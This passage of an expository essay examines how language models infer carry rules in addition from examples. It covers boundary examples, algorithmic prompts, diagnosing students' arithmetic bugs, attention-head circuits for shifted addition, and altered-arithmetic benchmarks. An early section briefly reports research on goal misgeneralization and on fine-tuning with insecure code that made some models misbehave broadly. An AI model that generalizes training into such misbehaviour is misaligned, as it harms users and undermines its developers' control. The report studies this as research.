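None of these studies measured preferences among carry rules. Their tasks mostly involved classifying text, continuing sequences or rewriting strings, and a model's preference for sentiment over punctuation doesn't show whether it would prefer a threshold to a rule about odd sums. The same method would work for carry rules, but the most closely competing rules pose a problem.

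Thresholds 10 and 11 disagree only when a column totals exactly 10, where only threshold 10 requires a carry. The test therefore can't balance these columns with ones where only threshold 11 requires a carry, and a model that carried in every column would score 100% for threshold 10. To catch this, the tester would have to add columns on which the two rules agree, especially totals of 9 and 11, and check that the model carries on 11 but not on 9.

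The tester would also have to decide how much the prompt should let the model rely on its prior. Given a plus sign and two short numbers, a current model will almost certainly add correctly, even if the examples also fit other rules. Replacing the plus sign with an unfamiliar symbol would make the examples matter more. Even then, the model might recognise addition from the example answers because it already knows the rule, rather than learn it from the examples.

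### The same test for learned behaviour

The disambiguation test also works for behaviour that a system learns through training, where the "examples" are the situations it trained on. The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" fitted every training level equally well.

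When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still get over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Levels with the coin somewhere else are disambiguating examples, and including a small proportion of them in training made the agent miss the coin less often.

More varied training data can also change which rule a model learns, even when every example still fits both candidate rules. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models could learn either an abstract rule or a shortcut based on which tokens usually filled which role. The test reversed those roles. When the shortcut had worked on every training example, models trained with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed the test, but models trained with larger vocabularies passed.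 One plausible reason is that with a larger vocabulary, the shortcut requires memorising more associations, which makes the abstract rule simpler.

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of examples creates the same kind of ambiguity. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model learned to answer with 19th-century bird names. The training data fitted both "use old names for birds" and "behave as if it were the 19th century", and the model began to act as if it came from that century on other subjects too. Similarly, examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general", and fine-tuning on them has made some models misbehave in conversations unrelated to code.

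*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the second result depends on how far pretraining has gone when the model is fine-tuned. The researchers applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. Some copies became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect switched repeatedly as pretraining went on. The fine-tuning examples were identical, so the difference came from what each copy had learned before fine-tuning.

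Earlier training can also create such a link between two behaviours. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), models first learned from documents that associated two behaviours with the same character. Fine-tuning on one behaviour then also produced the other, although the link had not been visible before fine-tuning.

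## Writing the carry rule into the demonstrations

If we can't rely on a model to prefer the right carry rule, we can write the rule into the examples. Zhou and colleagues do this with an algorithmic prompt, a set of worked sums that shows every step of the procedure and the calculation behind it. In *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically*, Zhou and Sedghi (2023) say that the prompt explains each step "with sufficient detail so there is no room for misinterpretation". How much room remains depends on what the reader already knows.

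### One sum, step by step

The prompt's first example works through 128 + 367 = 495. It turns each number into a list of digits and adds the columns from right to left. At each column, it copies the remaining digits, takes the last digit from each list and adds both to the incoming carry. It then compares the total with 10, writes down the remainder after dividing by 10, and calculates the new carry.

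| Column | Digits remaining | Column total | Compared with 10 | Written digit | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1, 2, 8 and 3, 6, 7 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 15 > 10 | 5 | (15 − 5)/10 = 1 |
| Tens | 1, 2 and 3, 6 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 9 < 10 | 9 | (9 − 9)/10 = 0 |
| Hundreds | 1 and 3 | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | 4 < 10 | 4 | (4 − 4)/10 = 0 |

To get the carry, the prompt subtracts the digit it has just written from the column total and divides by ten. For a column total T, this is

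outgoing carry = (T − (T mod 10)) / 10

which always equals ⌊T/10⌋, the formula for ordinary addition.

A plain scratchpad for this sum would show only that the carries are 1, 0 and 0. Several wrong rules produce the same carries, including the odd-sum rule, the top-digit rule, "carry in the first column only" and every threshold from 11 to 15.

Copying the digits forward doesn't eliminate any of these rules, because it only shows which digits belong to each column. Writing 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 shows that the incoming carry is part of the total, which makes a rule based on the two digits alone look less natural but doesn't contradict it. The comparison 15 > 10 draws attention to the number ten, but it could also suggest the rule "carry when the total is more than ten", which is threshold 11. The example 128 + 367 doesn't rule this out, because none of its columns totals exactly 10.

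The carry equation is much more informative. If the written digit must be between 0 and 9 and the carry must be a whole number, each total has only one possible carry. The odd-sum rule, for example, would carry a 1 from 4 + 3, but (7 − s)/10 equals 1 only if the written digit s is −3. A reader who takes the equation as a general formula can therefore rule out all the wrong rules above.

However, the prompt never gives the general formula, only worked cases such as (15 − 5)/10 = 1. The reader has to work out that 15 is the column total and 5 is the digit just written, and has to know that % means "remainder". Someone who didn't know this could read "% 10" as "subtract ten if the number is more than ten", which fits 15 % 10 = 5, 9 % 10 = 9 and 4 % 10 = 4. Given a total of 10, they would write "10" in a single column and carry nothing, because (10 − 10)/10 = 0.

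The prompt's second example, 9980 + 29, rules out that reading by showing that 10 % 10 = 0 and (10 − 0)/10 = 1, so boundary columns are still useful when the examples include the calculation. But the prompt still fits the quus-like rule that stops carrying after the fourth column.

### Six kinds of prompt

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested the prompt on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to write computer code. Each prompt with examples used the same three sums, whose answers have at most five digits. The 2,000 test questions had answers of up to 19 digits, the length at which the algorithmic prompt began to reach the model's 8,000-token limit.

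| Prompt | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | Only the sum and its answer | 9.5% right at 19 digits |
| Chain of thought | Partial sums, such as 128 + 300 + 67 | No improvement on bare answers |
| Instructions only | The rule in words and formulas, with no worked sum | Accuracy fell as answers got longer |
| Scratchpad | The written digit and carry after each column | Extremely poor |
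| Detailed scratchpad | The same, plus each column total | Much better than the plain scratchpad |
| Algorithmic prompt | Every step, including the carry equation | 90.5% right at 19 digits |

The scores are out of date, but the gap between the prompts is striking because the model was the same throughout. The approach also raised accuracy on other procedures, from 16.7% to 65.6% on subtraction with 14-digit answers and from 5.5% to 79.7% on multiplication with seven-digit answers. On parity, the task of deciding whether a list of 20 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, accuracy rose from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

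The mistakes that remained in addition had little to do with carrying. The percentages in the error analysis correspond to 78 wrong answers out of nearly 2,000, so the model got about 96% right across all lengths. It miscalculated a new carry in only four of the 78 and never got a column total wrong. In 42 of them, it miscopied the remaining digits of the second number, and in 19 it miscounted that number's digits. (Some answers contained more than one mistake.)

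This procedure involves a lot of copying. To add two 18-digit numbers, the model has to write out 18 digits of each number at the first column, 17 at the second, and so on, for a total of 342 digits. Its first mistake usually came early in a sum, when it had the most digits to copy. If it had learned a procedure that stopped working after the fourth or fifth column, the mistakes would have come later.

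### Removing parts of the prompt

Zhou and colleagues removed some details from the demonstrations to find out which mattered. Accuracy dropped significantly when they left the carry calculation implicit, which they present as evidence that an ambiguous carry rule causes errors.

But the shortened prompt omits the comparison with ten and the remainder calculation that produces the written digit, as well as the carry equation. For the units column of 128 + 367, it gives 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, then writes the 5 and sets the next carry to 1. The prompt therefore explained both the written digit and the carry less fully, and the model wrote out less of its own working. Any of these changes could have lowered the score.

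Another version of the prompt did not copy the remaining digits at each column, so the model had to look up a digit by its position in the original list, and accuracy dropped again. An instruction to take the second digit of 1, 2, 8 has only one reasonable meaning, although Zhou and colleagues count this as ambiguity too. It is harder for a language model to follow than an instruction to take the last digit of a list it has just written. The drop therefore suggests that the full prompt helped partly by making the steps easier.

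The researchers also replaced most of the prompt's sentences with symbols while keeping every calculation, which caused a small but clear drop in performance. Performance fell further when they replaced the keywords "Len" and "Max", for length and maximum, with the meaningless "VBZ" and "UXO". Using "Str" and "Min", which already mean something else in programming, caused a significant drop.

All of these versions still contained (15 − 5)/10 = 1, so the changes didn't make the carry rule any more ambiguous. A reader who relied only on the examples would treat the keywords as arbitrary names. The model evidently used what it had learned about them in training, as it also had to do to interpret the % sign in the remainder step.

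### Wrong steps in the examples

If a model already knows how to add, it might ignore the explanation and copy only the format. Zhou and colleagues tested this by putting mistakes into the algorithmic prompt. They changed the second digit in column additions, so that 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 became 8 + 6 + 0 = 15, and left everything else alone. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained such a mistake, and fell to nearly zero when every step did.

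The model was clearly using the worked steps. In another check, all of its intermediate steps were right whenever its final answer was right. But in tests by Barman and colleagues, most of Qwen3-32B's correct answers followed incorrect working.

These results seem to conflict with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which found that wrong examples often do little harm. Replacing the labels in few-shot prompts with random ones, so that a positive review might be labelled negative, barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. When the possible labels were unknown, even random English words as labels worked significantly better than no labels.

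Zhou and colleagues conclude that algorithmic prompts make a model follow the examples more closely than other prompts do. That may be true, but the two experiments used different kinds of mistake. Random labels are noise, and some are right by chance. The closest equivalent in addition is the prompt with occasional mistakes, which also did little harm. A prompt that is wrong at every step gives the model a consistent pattern to copy. The tasks also differ. A model that already knows how to judge a review can do so in one step, but a model copying the algorithmic format has to use each line it writes to produce the next.

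The drop to nearly zero also doesn't show which wrong rule the model learned, if it learned one. The mistakes didn't change the carry equation, so they didn't demonstrate a different carry rule. One reading of the altered prompt is "reduce the second digit by one, then add". The answer to 45 + 27 would then be 61, because 5 + 6 = 11 and 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Another reading is "write the second digit as one less than it is, but give the original total". That produces false statements such as 5 + 6 + 0 = 12 but still gives the correct answer, 72. The low score rules out the second reading for most sums. The model may have followed the first, or the contradictions may just have disrupted its addition.

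### Ambiguity or too little working

The algorithmic prompt makes the carry rule clearer, but it also makes the model write much more for each column. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token and can use what it has already written, so writing more lets it split the problem into smaller steps. This might improve accuracy even if the model could infer the rule without this prompt.

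Zhou and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that a longer prompt is better whatever it contains. In a test that mixed addition and subtraction, they added bare examples until the prompt was as long as the algorithmic one, but accuracy was no better than with six examples. The test did not control for how much the model wrote, because with bare examples it wrote only the answer.

The instructions-only prompt had the opposite combination, with the rule stated and no written working. If ambiguity had been the only problem, this prompt should have solved it, but accuracy still fell with length. One sentence in the prompt is unclear, because it says to carry when the "sum of the two digits is greater than 9", which taken literally leaves out the incoming carry. The formulas below that sentence do include it.

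The poor result with the plain scratchpad is also inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that its rigid format kept the model from using sums it had memorised, without being clear enough to teach the rule. Adding the column totals helped a great deal. It made the rule clearer, but it also gave the model a place to work out each total before choosing the digit and the carry. The researchers found that commas between digits worked better than spaces with this model, although a comma gives no information about when to carry.

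Even a steady decline in accuracy with length fits both explanations. Suppose a model always carries at 9 and makes no other mistakes. It gets a sum right only if no column totals 9, and about 9.5% of columns do. It would get about 74% of three-column sums right (0.905³) and about 15% of 19-column sums (0.905¹⁹). A model that used the correct rule but made random errors in 9.5% of columns would have the same scores.

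The paper doesn't report which wrong rule, if any, the model followed under the weaker prompts. Writing out the procedure helped a great deal in the experiments, but the idea that the other prompts failed because they were ambiguous is still a conjecture.

### Sorting wrong answers by rule

The wrong answers themselves could help to decide between the explanations. A useful test sum would have a different answer under each likely carry rule. The sum 3265 + 5744, which earlier determined two thresholds, also does this quite well:

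| Carry rule | Answer to 3265 + 5744 |
|---|---|
| Column total is 10 or more (correct) | 9009 |
| Column total is 9 or more | 19019 |
| Column total is 11 or more | 8909 |
| Digit sum is 10 or more, ignoring the incoming carry | 8009 |
| Digit sum is odd | 9919 |
| Top digit is larger than bottom digit | 8019 |

One answer still wouldn't be enough, because forgetting the carry from the hundreds would also give 8009. A rule that explained the wrong answers on some sums would also have to predict the answers on others.

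Researchers studying children's arithmetic developed this method in the 1970s. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a system that represents addition or subtraction as a network of smaller procedures, such as adding a column or writing down a carry. Each procedure has a correct version and some faulty ones, called bugs. To diagnose a student, the system runs the network with different bugs, alone or in combination, to find a version that gives the student's answers.

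A teacher had thought for much of a school year that one student's errors were random. In a word problem, the student added 2975 and 1828 and got 3191 instead of 4803. Whenever a column needed a carry, he wrote the 1 and left out the units digit. From the right, the column sums were 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. The teacher saw only the final answer, so the mistake looked like trouble with word problems.

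The researchers used the same network in BUGGY, a game that trained teachers to find bugs by choosing new sums for a simulated student. In one game, the program started with 17 + 5 = 13. A team of teachers guessed that the student was adding the two digits of each column total together, so that 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. They tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and the answers, 15 and 23, fitted their guess. But the student was adding up all the digits in the problem, which gives the same three answers. For 21 + 39, the teachers' rule gives 51 and the student's gives 15.

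The teachers had picked sums much like the original, so the answers couldn't help them distinguish the two rules. Brown, Burton and colleagues recommend always having at least two explanations in mind and choosing problems for which those explanations predict different answers. The disambiguation test does this for a language model, and the model's wrong answers can also reveal a rule the tester hadn't expected.

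The standard for identifying a bug should be strict. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) distinguish bugs from slips, which are unintended actions. They say a student has a bug only if a procedure predicts the exact digits of the wrong answers and accounts for a whole test. By this standard, ambiguity would be a convincing explanation for errors under the weaker prompts if one wrong rule predicted the exact digits of most of a model's answers. If the errors fell in different columns and followed no rule, poor execution would be more likely.

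Some bugs can't be distinguished by their answers alone. One student might add each column without carrying and write the number of carries at the front, which makes 38 + 46 equal 174. Another might put the carried 1 beside the 3 instead of adding it, so that the tens column becomes 13 + 4, and also get 174. A language model might use a rule that nobody has thought to list. In *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018) infer how a student has wrongly combined basic skills instead of relying on a list of bugs prepared in advance.

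The experiment would also need to vary the clarity of the rule separately from the amount of writing. One prompt could replace (15 − 5)/10 = 1 with a true line of similar length that is unrelated to the carry, such as 15 + 5 − 5 = 15. If the replacement caused errors that followed a wrong carry rule, ambiguity would be the likely cause. If accuracy barely changed, the full prompt's advantage would come mostly from the extra writing or from its other lines. Another prompt could state the rule in a sentence and keep the working short.

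Bie and colleagues have done part of this work by sorting recent models' wrong sums into types. The errors at boundary columns largely fit a pattern of independent slips, equally likely at each such column, which suggests faulty execution. But their prompts had no examples, so the study can't show what causes errors when a model has to learn the rule from its prompt.

### Whether current models still need such prompts

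Current models have seen much ordinary addition in training and often write out their reasoning without examples. Worked examples already seemed less useful by 2025, when *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that traditional ones were largely ineffective for the open models it tested. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that the reasoning in the examples is simpler than what the models can produce themselves.

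Supplying the full addition procedure has mixed effects on newer models. Barman and colleagues tested three prompts on 700 sums of two numbers with 5 to 35 digits: their own, which contains the procedure, one asking for the answer directly, and one asking for a chain of thought. For Qwen3-32B, the procedure gave the best results from 20 digits upwards. For the other models, at least one of the two simpler prompts did better at every length, except for one model at ten digits.

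Recording the state of the sum after every column gave the models more chances to make mistakes, and for most of them this apparently outweighed any benefit. The researchers had turned off the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning mode, so the results don't show how the procedure would affect a model that could reason at length first.

A detailed prompt can also affect which method a model uses. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested two Gemini models, Flash and Pro, and a DeepSeek model on additions of different lengths. A formula relating accuracy to length fitted Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Pro, possibly because Pro used different methods for different lengths. The researchers then wrote a prompt that made the models split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a set procedure. They avoided the word "addition" to make the models less likely to use a method they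 already knew. With this prompt, the formula fitted all three models.

So there is little reason to teach a current model when to carry in an ordinary sum. An algorithmic prompt may still be worthwhile if the model has to follow a particular procedure or the procedure is new to it.

### Choosing a remedy

Someone who wants a model to follow a particular carry rule has at least four options, which they can combine:

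| Remedy | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary examples | Wrong rules that the examples happen to fit, and mistakes in execution | Very little text, but the writer must anticipate the wrong rules |
| A stated rule | Unclear wording, and mistakes in execution | A sentence or two |
| Explicit calculation | Copying mistakes, and what happens beyond the cases shown | Long examples and long answers |
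| Running code | Whether the program uses the intended rule | Access to a tool that runs code |

Boundary examples are short enough to include in almost any prompt. The sum 3265 + 5744 = 9009 takes up no more room than an easy one and excludes many more rules. But a model may fail to use what makes the example informative, or may still follow a rule it is strongly biased toward, as text-davinci-002 did when examples contradicted its bias toward sentiment over punctuation.

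A stated rule excludes far more alternatives at once than a worked example does, including rules the writer never thought of. It should say "carry 1 when the column total, including any incoming carry, is 10 or more", since "when the digits add up to 10 or more" leaves out the incoming carry and so describes a different rule. A boundary example beside the rule can show what the words mean. Neither the rule nor the example helps a model that already identifies the right rule but can't keep track of a long sum.

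Explicit calculation helps with both problems but requires much more text. The prompt by Zhou and colleagues uses roughly a thousand characters to explain 128 + 367, compared with about 20 for the bare question and answer. Because the model copies all the remaining digits at every column, doubling the length of the numbers roughly quadruples the number of digits it copies.

Long calculations can also disrupt other reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues found when they put the addition procedure into a prompt for solving word problems. They then used two copies of the model, one to work through the problem and another, with the algorithmic prompt, to do the additions. On word problems with large numbers, this raised the proportion of correct additions from 61.9% to 98.4% and the proportion of correct final answers from 27.4% to 55.8%. But the proportion of problems that the model set up correctly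 fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, apparently because the special markers it used to request an addition interfered with its reasoning.

For ordinary addition, running code is the most reliable choice, because the computer does the carrying. For an unusual rule, the model still has to work out the rule before writing the program, so ambiguous examples could lead it to write the wrong program. But a person can read the program and see whether it carries at 10 or 11. Zhou and colleagues point out that a calculator doesn't help with more abstract procedures, where a model has to apply some steps flexibly.

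## What models do when the examples contradict ordinary addition

When a model adds correctly after a few ordinary worked sums, it may have inferred the rule from them, or it may have recognised addition and relied on its training. Examples that contradict ordinary addition help to tell these apart, as the deliberately wrong steps in the algorithmic prompt did. If a prompt gives 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asks for 3 + 3, a model that ignores the examples will answer 6, while one that learns from them should answer 7.

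An answer of 7 still doesn't show which rule the model learned. The model could have added the two numbers and then added 1, or doubled one of them and added 1. It could also have ignored the questions and continued the sequence of answers 3, 5, 7. The last three columns of the table show what each rule gives for three possible questions.

| Rule | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 3 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 5 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
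| a + b + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 2a + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| 2b + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Next odd number | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The three formulas give different answers to 3 + 4, and all four rules give different answers to 5 + 2. The formulas agree on 3 + 3 because the two numbers are the same. One more example with two different numbers, such as 4 + 3 = 8, would leave a + b + 1 as the only rule that fits.

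### When base 8 looks like base 10

Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7 and carries at 8, so sums without carries, like the earlier base-8 examples, also fit base 10. The absence of 8s and 9s is only weak evidence for base 8, since eight random decimal digits would avoid both about 17% of the time.

Random examples usually include a carry. About 24% of random two-digit sums in base 8 have none, so three of them in a row would leave the two bases indistinguishable only about 1% of the time. But a carry can introduce a different ambiguity. Each one changes the written answer by a fixed amount compared with ordinary addition:

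| Columns that carry in base 8 | Base-8 sum | Ordinary answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Units only | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 2 |
| Second column only | 52 + 43 = 115 | 95 | 20 |
| Both | 66 + 55 = 143 | 121 | 22 |

If both columns carry in every example, the examples also fit the rule "add as usual, then add 22". Both columns carry in about 30% of random two-digit sums in base 8. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, mention earlier work suggesting that language models may use the add-22 shortcut.

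Test questions, like examples, can have the same answer under more than one rule. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a set of arithmetic and algebra problems in base nine, which the model had to use without being told. The researchers solved 7,278 of the problems as if the numbers were decimal and removed 953 (13%) because a model could get those right without using base nine.

### Learning to add one more

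Ye and colleagues tested six models on "off-by-one addition", where every answer is 1 more than the ordinary sum. The models had between 7 and 14 billion weights, and the prompts held up to 32 examples with random numbers below 1,000. They excluded any question whose answer matched an example's answer, so that a model couldn't succeed by copying.

All six models improved with more examples. Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) were almost perfect with eight. Ordinary addition would have scored zero, so the models must have learned something from the examples.

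A model could get off-by-one sums right without using the examples. Ye and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on an equal mix of ordinary addition and off-by-two addition. These networks got 76% of off-by-one sums right, even though off-by-one prompts had never appeared in training. But they got only 16% of the ordinary sums and 11% of the off-by-two sums right. Apparently, they gave answers halfway between those of their two training tasks, whatever the examples showed. A convincing test therefore has to check that the same model gives different answers when the examples change.

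### The heads that carry the correction

To find out how a model does this, Ye and colleagues studied Gemma-2 9B, which has 672 attention heads. They used path patching, which swaps values between two runs of the same network. One run had ordinary examples (1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4) and the other had shifted ones (1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5), and both ended with 3 + 3.

The researchers then repeated the shifted run, but replaced one head's output with its output from the ordinary run. They let this change reach only one later part of the network. If the answer moved from 7 back towards 6, that head had helped add the extra 1 through that path.

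To measure the effect, let D be the model's score for the ordinary answer minus its score for the shifted answer. Then

share of the shift removed = (D after the swap − D in the shifted run) / (D in the ordinary run − D in the shifted run)

A share of 0 means the swap made no difference, and a share of 1 means it fully restored the preference for ordinary addition. One head, in layer 39 of 42, had a share of 0.27 by itself.

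The experiments pointed to 18 heads in three groups. By the time the model reaches the equals sign in 1 + 1 = 3, it has prepared the ordinary answer, 2. At the 3, eight heads use information from the equals sign to register the difference between the expected answer and the one shown. Six more heads, which Ye and colleagues call function induction heads, act at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer 3 + 3. They draw on the answers in the examples and carry the "+1" to the new question.

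The other four heads, in the last two layers, seem to help finalise the output. Together, they push towards the ordinary answer and against the shifted one. Ye and colleagues suggest that they weigh the two answers against each other, but say that they don't fully understand why these heads exist.

Several heads each contribute part of the "+1". For an ordinary answer x, one function induction head raises the score of x + 1, while another raises the scores of all digits above x. Some weaker heads lower the scores of x and x − 1. When the researchers added the combined output of these heads to an unrelated prompt, "2=2, 3=", the model shifted towards 4 instead of 3.

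The clearest evidence comes from disabling the six function induction heads. With 16 single-digit examples in the prompt, the full model got 86% of off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs with those from the ordinary run, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. Setting the six heads' outputs to zero had the same effect as replacing them, so the ordinary answers didn't come from the swapped-in values.

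The six heads are therefore necessary for the shift, but they don't explain all of it. The full set of 18 heads reproduced about 78% of the difference between the two runs, and adding six others raised this to 89%. Ye and colleagues found similar groups in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, though the finalising heads in Mistral were less distinct.

### Which corrections are easy to learn

When the model lost the "+1", it went back to perfect ordinary addition. This suggests that it had been doing ordinary addition and then adjusting the result. The ordinary and shifted runs also began to differ noticeably only after layer 25, which fits this explanation. For a model like this, a rule should be easy to infer if it makes a simple change to the ordinary answer, even if the rule is unfamiliar.

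Bigger shifts were generally harder for the models to learn, but Gemma-2 did well when every answer was 10 too high or too low. It reads numbers one digit at a time, and adding or subtracting 10 often changes only one digit.

Base 8 needs a correction that applies only to some sums. Ye and colleagues used two-digit sums whose answers also had two digits, so the correction was always either nothing or 2. They gave Gemma-2 32 examples per prompt and tested 100 prompts for each of three cases:

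| Units total | Example | Correction needed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | None | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50, not 48 | Add 2, which changes both digits | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43, not 41 | Add 2, which changes only the last digit | 14% |

Most of the wrong answers in the last two rows were the ordinary sums. In another 16% of the sums with a units total of 8 or 9, the model changed only the first digit. For 13 + 35, that would give 58, which isn't a valid number in base 8. The model also changed some answers that needed no correction. Disabling the six function induction heads made it give the ordinary answer in all 300 cases, so the same heads seem to handle both tasks.

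The model could infer a correction that applied to every sum, but it could not work out when to apply a correction that depended on a carry. Its overall accuracy would hide this failure, because it would get nearly all the sums without carries right by adding normally.

The same difficulty could affect unusual carry rules in base 10. Suppose the examples follow the rule "carry at 11 or more", so that 23 + 17 = 30. The model would have to subtract 10 from the ordinary sum, but only when the units total exactly 10. Random examples would rarely show this correction, and the model would also have to work out when it applied. These experiments did not test this rule, and they used fairly small models that had to answer without writing out any working.

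### Giving familiar symbols new meanings

Examples can also change what a symbol means. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) reports a small test in which a minus sign meant addition. After seeing 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 11 for 8 − 3, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 5.

The examples also fit "double the first number and subtract 3", but that rule would give 13, so the question distinguishes it from addition. However, 11 was also the answer to the first example, so a model could have got 11 by copying that answer. Ye and colleagues excluded this possibility from their tests.

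*The Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory for Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with two sets of examples. After 2 − 3 = 5 and 7 − 4 = 11, the models answered 23 to 15 − 8, which is correct if the minus sign means addition. After 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20, their answers differed. The paper rightly calls these examples ambiguous. They fit both addition and "subtract, then multiply by ten", which gives 70 for 15 − 8. Both pairs of numbers are in the ratio 11 to 9, the only ratio for which the two rules agree.

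A much larger test comes from O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*. They altered arithmetic in nine ways, such as adding a constant to every result, swapping the meanings of the symbols, or writing the result in another base. Each model answered five sets of 405 questions. When the models had to infer the rule from examples, three of them got these proportions right:

| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
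|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 87.7% |

The scores of almost 20% without examples are coincidental, because some questions have the same answer under ordinary addition and the new rule. For instance, if "+" means multiplication, 2 + 2 is still 4. Once O'Brien and colleagues removed such questions, no model scored above 0.4% without examples.

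The researchers also stated the rule in the prompt to separate inferring a rule from applying it. Qwen2.5 72B then got 81.7% right without any examples, compared with 51.3% when it had 512 examples but no stated rule. It could apply most of the rules, so many of its errors with examples must have come from failing to infer the rule.

With few examples, the models tended to fall back on ordinary arithmetic, but with more, they made new kinds of mistakes as they tried to apply the altered rules. Extra training in mathematics didn't help. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 25.3% with eight examples, slightly below the general version, and didn't improve with more examples.

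An apparently wrong answer could also come from a different rule that fits all the examples. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to turn each model's explanation into a short program. If the program reproduced every example and the model's own answer, they counted the answer as correct. This method gives credit for other valid rules without listing them beforehand, but it depends on the model explaining its rule clearly.

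### Knowing the new rule and still getting it wrong

When the prompt states the new rule, a model doesn't have to infer it from examples, so errors come from misunderstanding the statement, ignoring it or miscalculating. The wrong answer often helps identify the cause. For 25 + 16 in base 8, an answer of 41 suggests ordinary addition, 33 suggests base 8 with a forgotten carry, and 63 suggests the "add 22" shortcut.

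De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, replaced every digit and operator with a new symbol and gave the models the full key. At the easiest level, the symbols were meaningless strings of letters. At the hardest, they were words that formed a question, so that 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". Every level used the same five sums, ten times each.

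GPT-4o always tried to do the sum and never answered the question about France, but its accuracy fell from 94% at the easiest level to 40% at the hardest. It evidently identified the right task, so most of its errors came from translating the symbols or adding the numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, fell only from 100% to 94%, and all of o1's errors came from answering the question in words.

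At the hardest level, DeepSeek's reasoning model, r1, gave an answer to the sum only 74% of the time, and 40% of its responses were correct. The paper gives r1 and GPT-4o identical accuracy at four of the five levels, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

Models can also explain a new rule correctly and then fail to follow it. In a task from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), the prompt defines new arithmetic operators and a procedure for applying several in a row. In one case, OpenAI's o3-mini described the procedure correctly but left out the last operation, a subtraction, when carrying it out.

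In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models on addition problems in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts at each. For base 7, they instructed the models to carry 1 when a "digit-sum reaches 7". On three-digit base-7 sums, the smallest model got 8% right on its first attempt but solved 98% at least once in 32 attempts.

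If the model had a fixed wrong rule, it would usually fail the same sums every time. Instead, its results were close to what an independent 8% chance of success per attempt would produce, which is about 93% of problems solved within 32 attempts. The model could evidently add in base 7 but rarely managed it. It may have made slips in calculation or gone back to base 10 on some attempts, and the scores alone don't show which. In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at least once.

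*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of both kinds of failure in a single answer. A small reasoning model was asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, where the correct answer is 146. The model added 6 and 5 to get 11 and correctly worked out that in base 7 it should write 4 and carry 1, but it then gave the final answer as 116, the ordinary sum.

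The same model got 146 when the researchers made its reasoning begin with the word "Okay". With this opening, it wrote a longer response, in which it converted both numbers to base 10 and confirmed that 48 + 35 = 83, which is 146 in base 7. Nguyen and colleagues found that such openings improved performance by up to 60% on problems of this kind. The opening word gives no information about the carry rule, so the improvement must have come from how the model applied what it already knew.

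## Carry errors when models add long numbers

Current models can do ordinary addition without examples, but they can still get long sums wrong. A 100-digit answer with one wrong digit is wrong, so a method that works in nearly every column can fail on a large share of long sums.

Suppose a model makes mistakes only in boundary columns, where the total is 9 or 10, and has the same chance p of a mistake in each one, whatever happened in the others. Its chance of getting a sum with n boundary columns right is

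(1 − p)ⁿ

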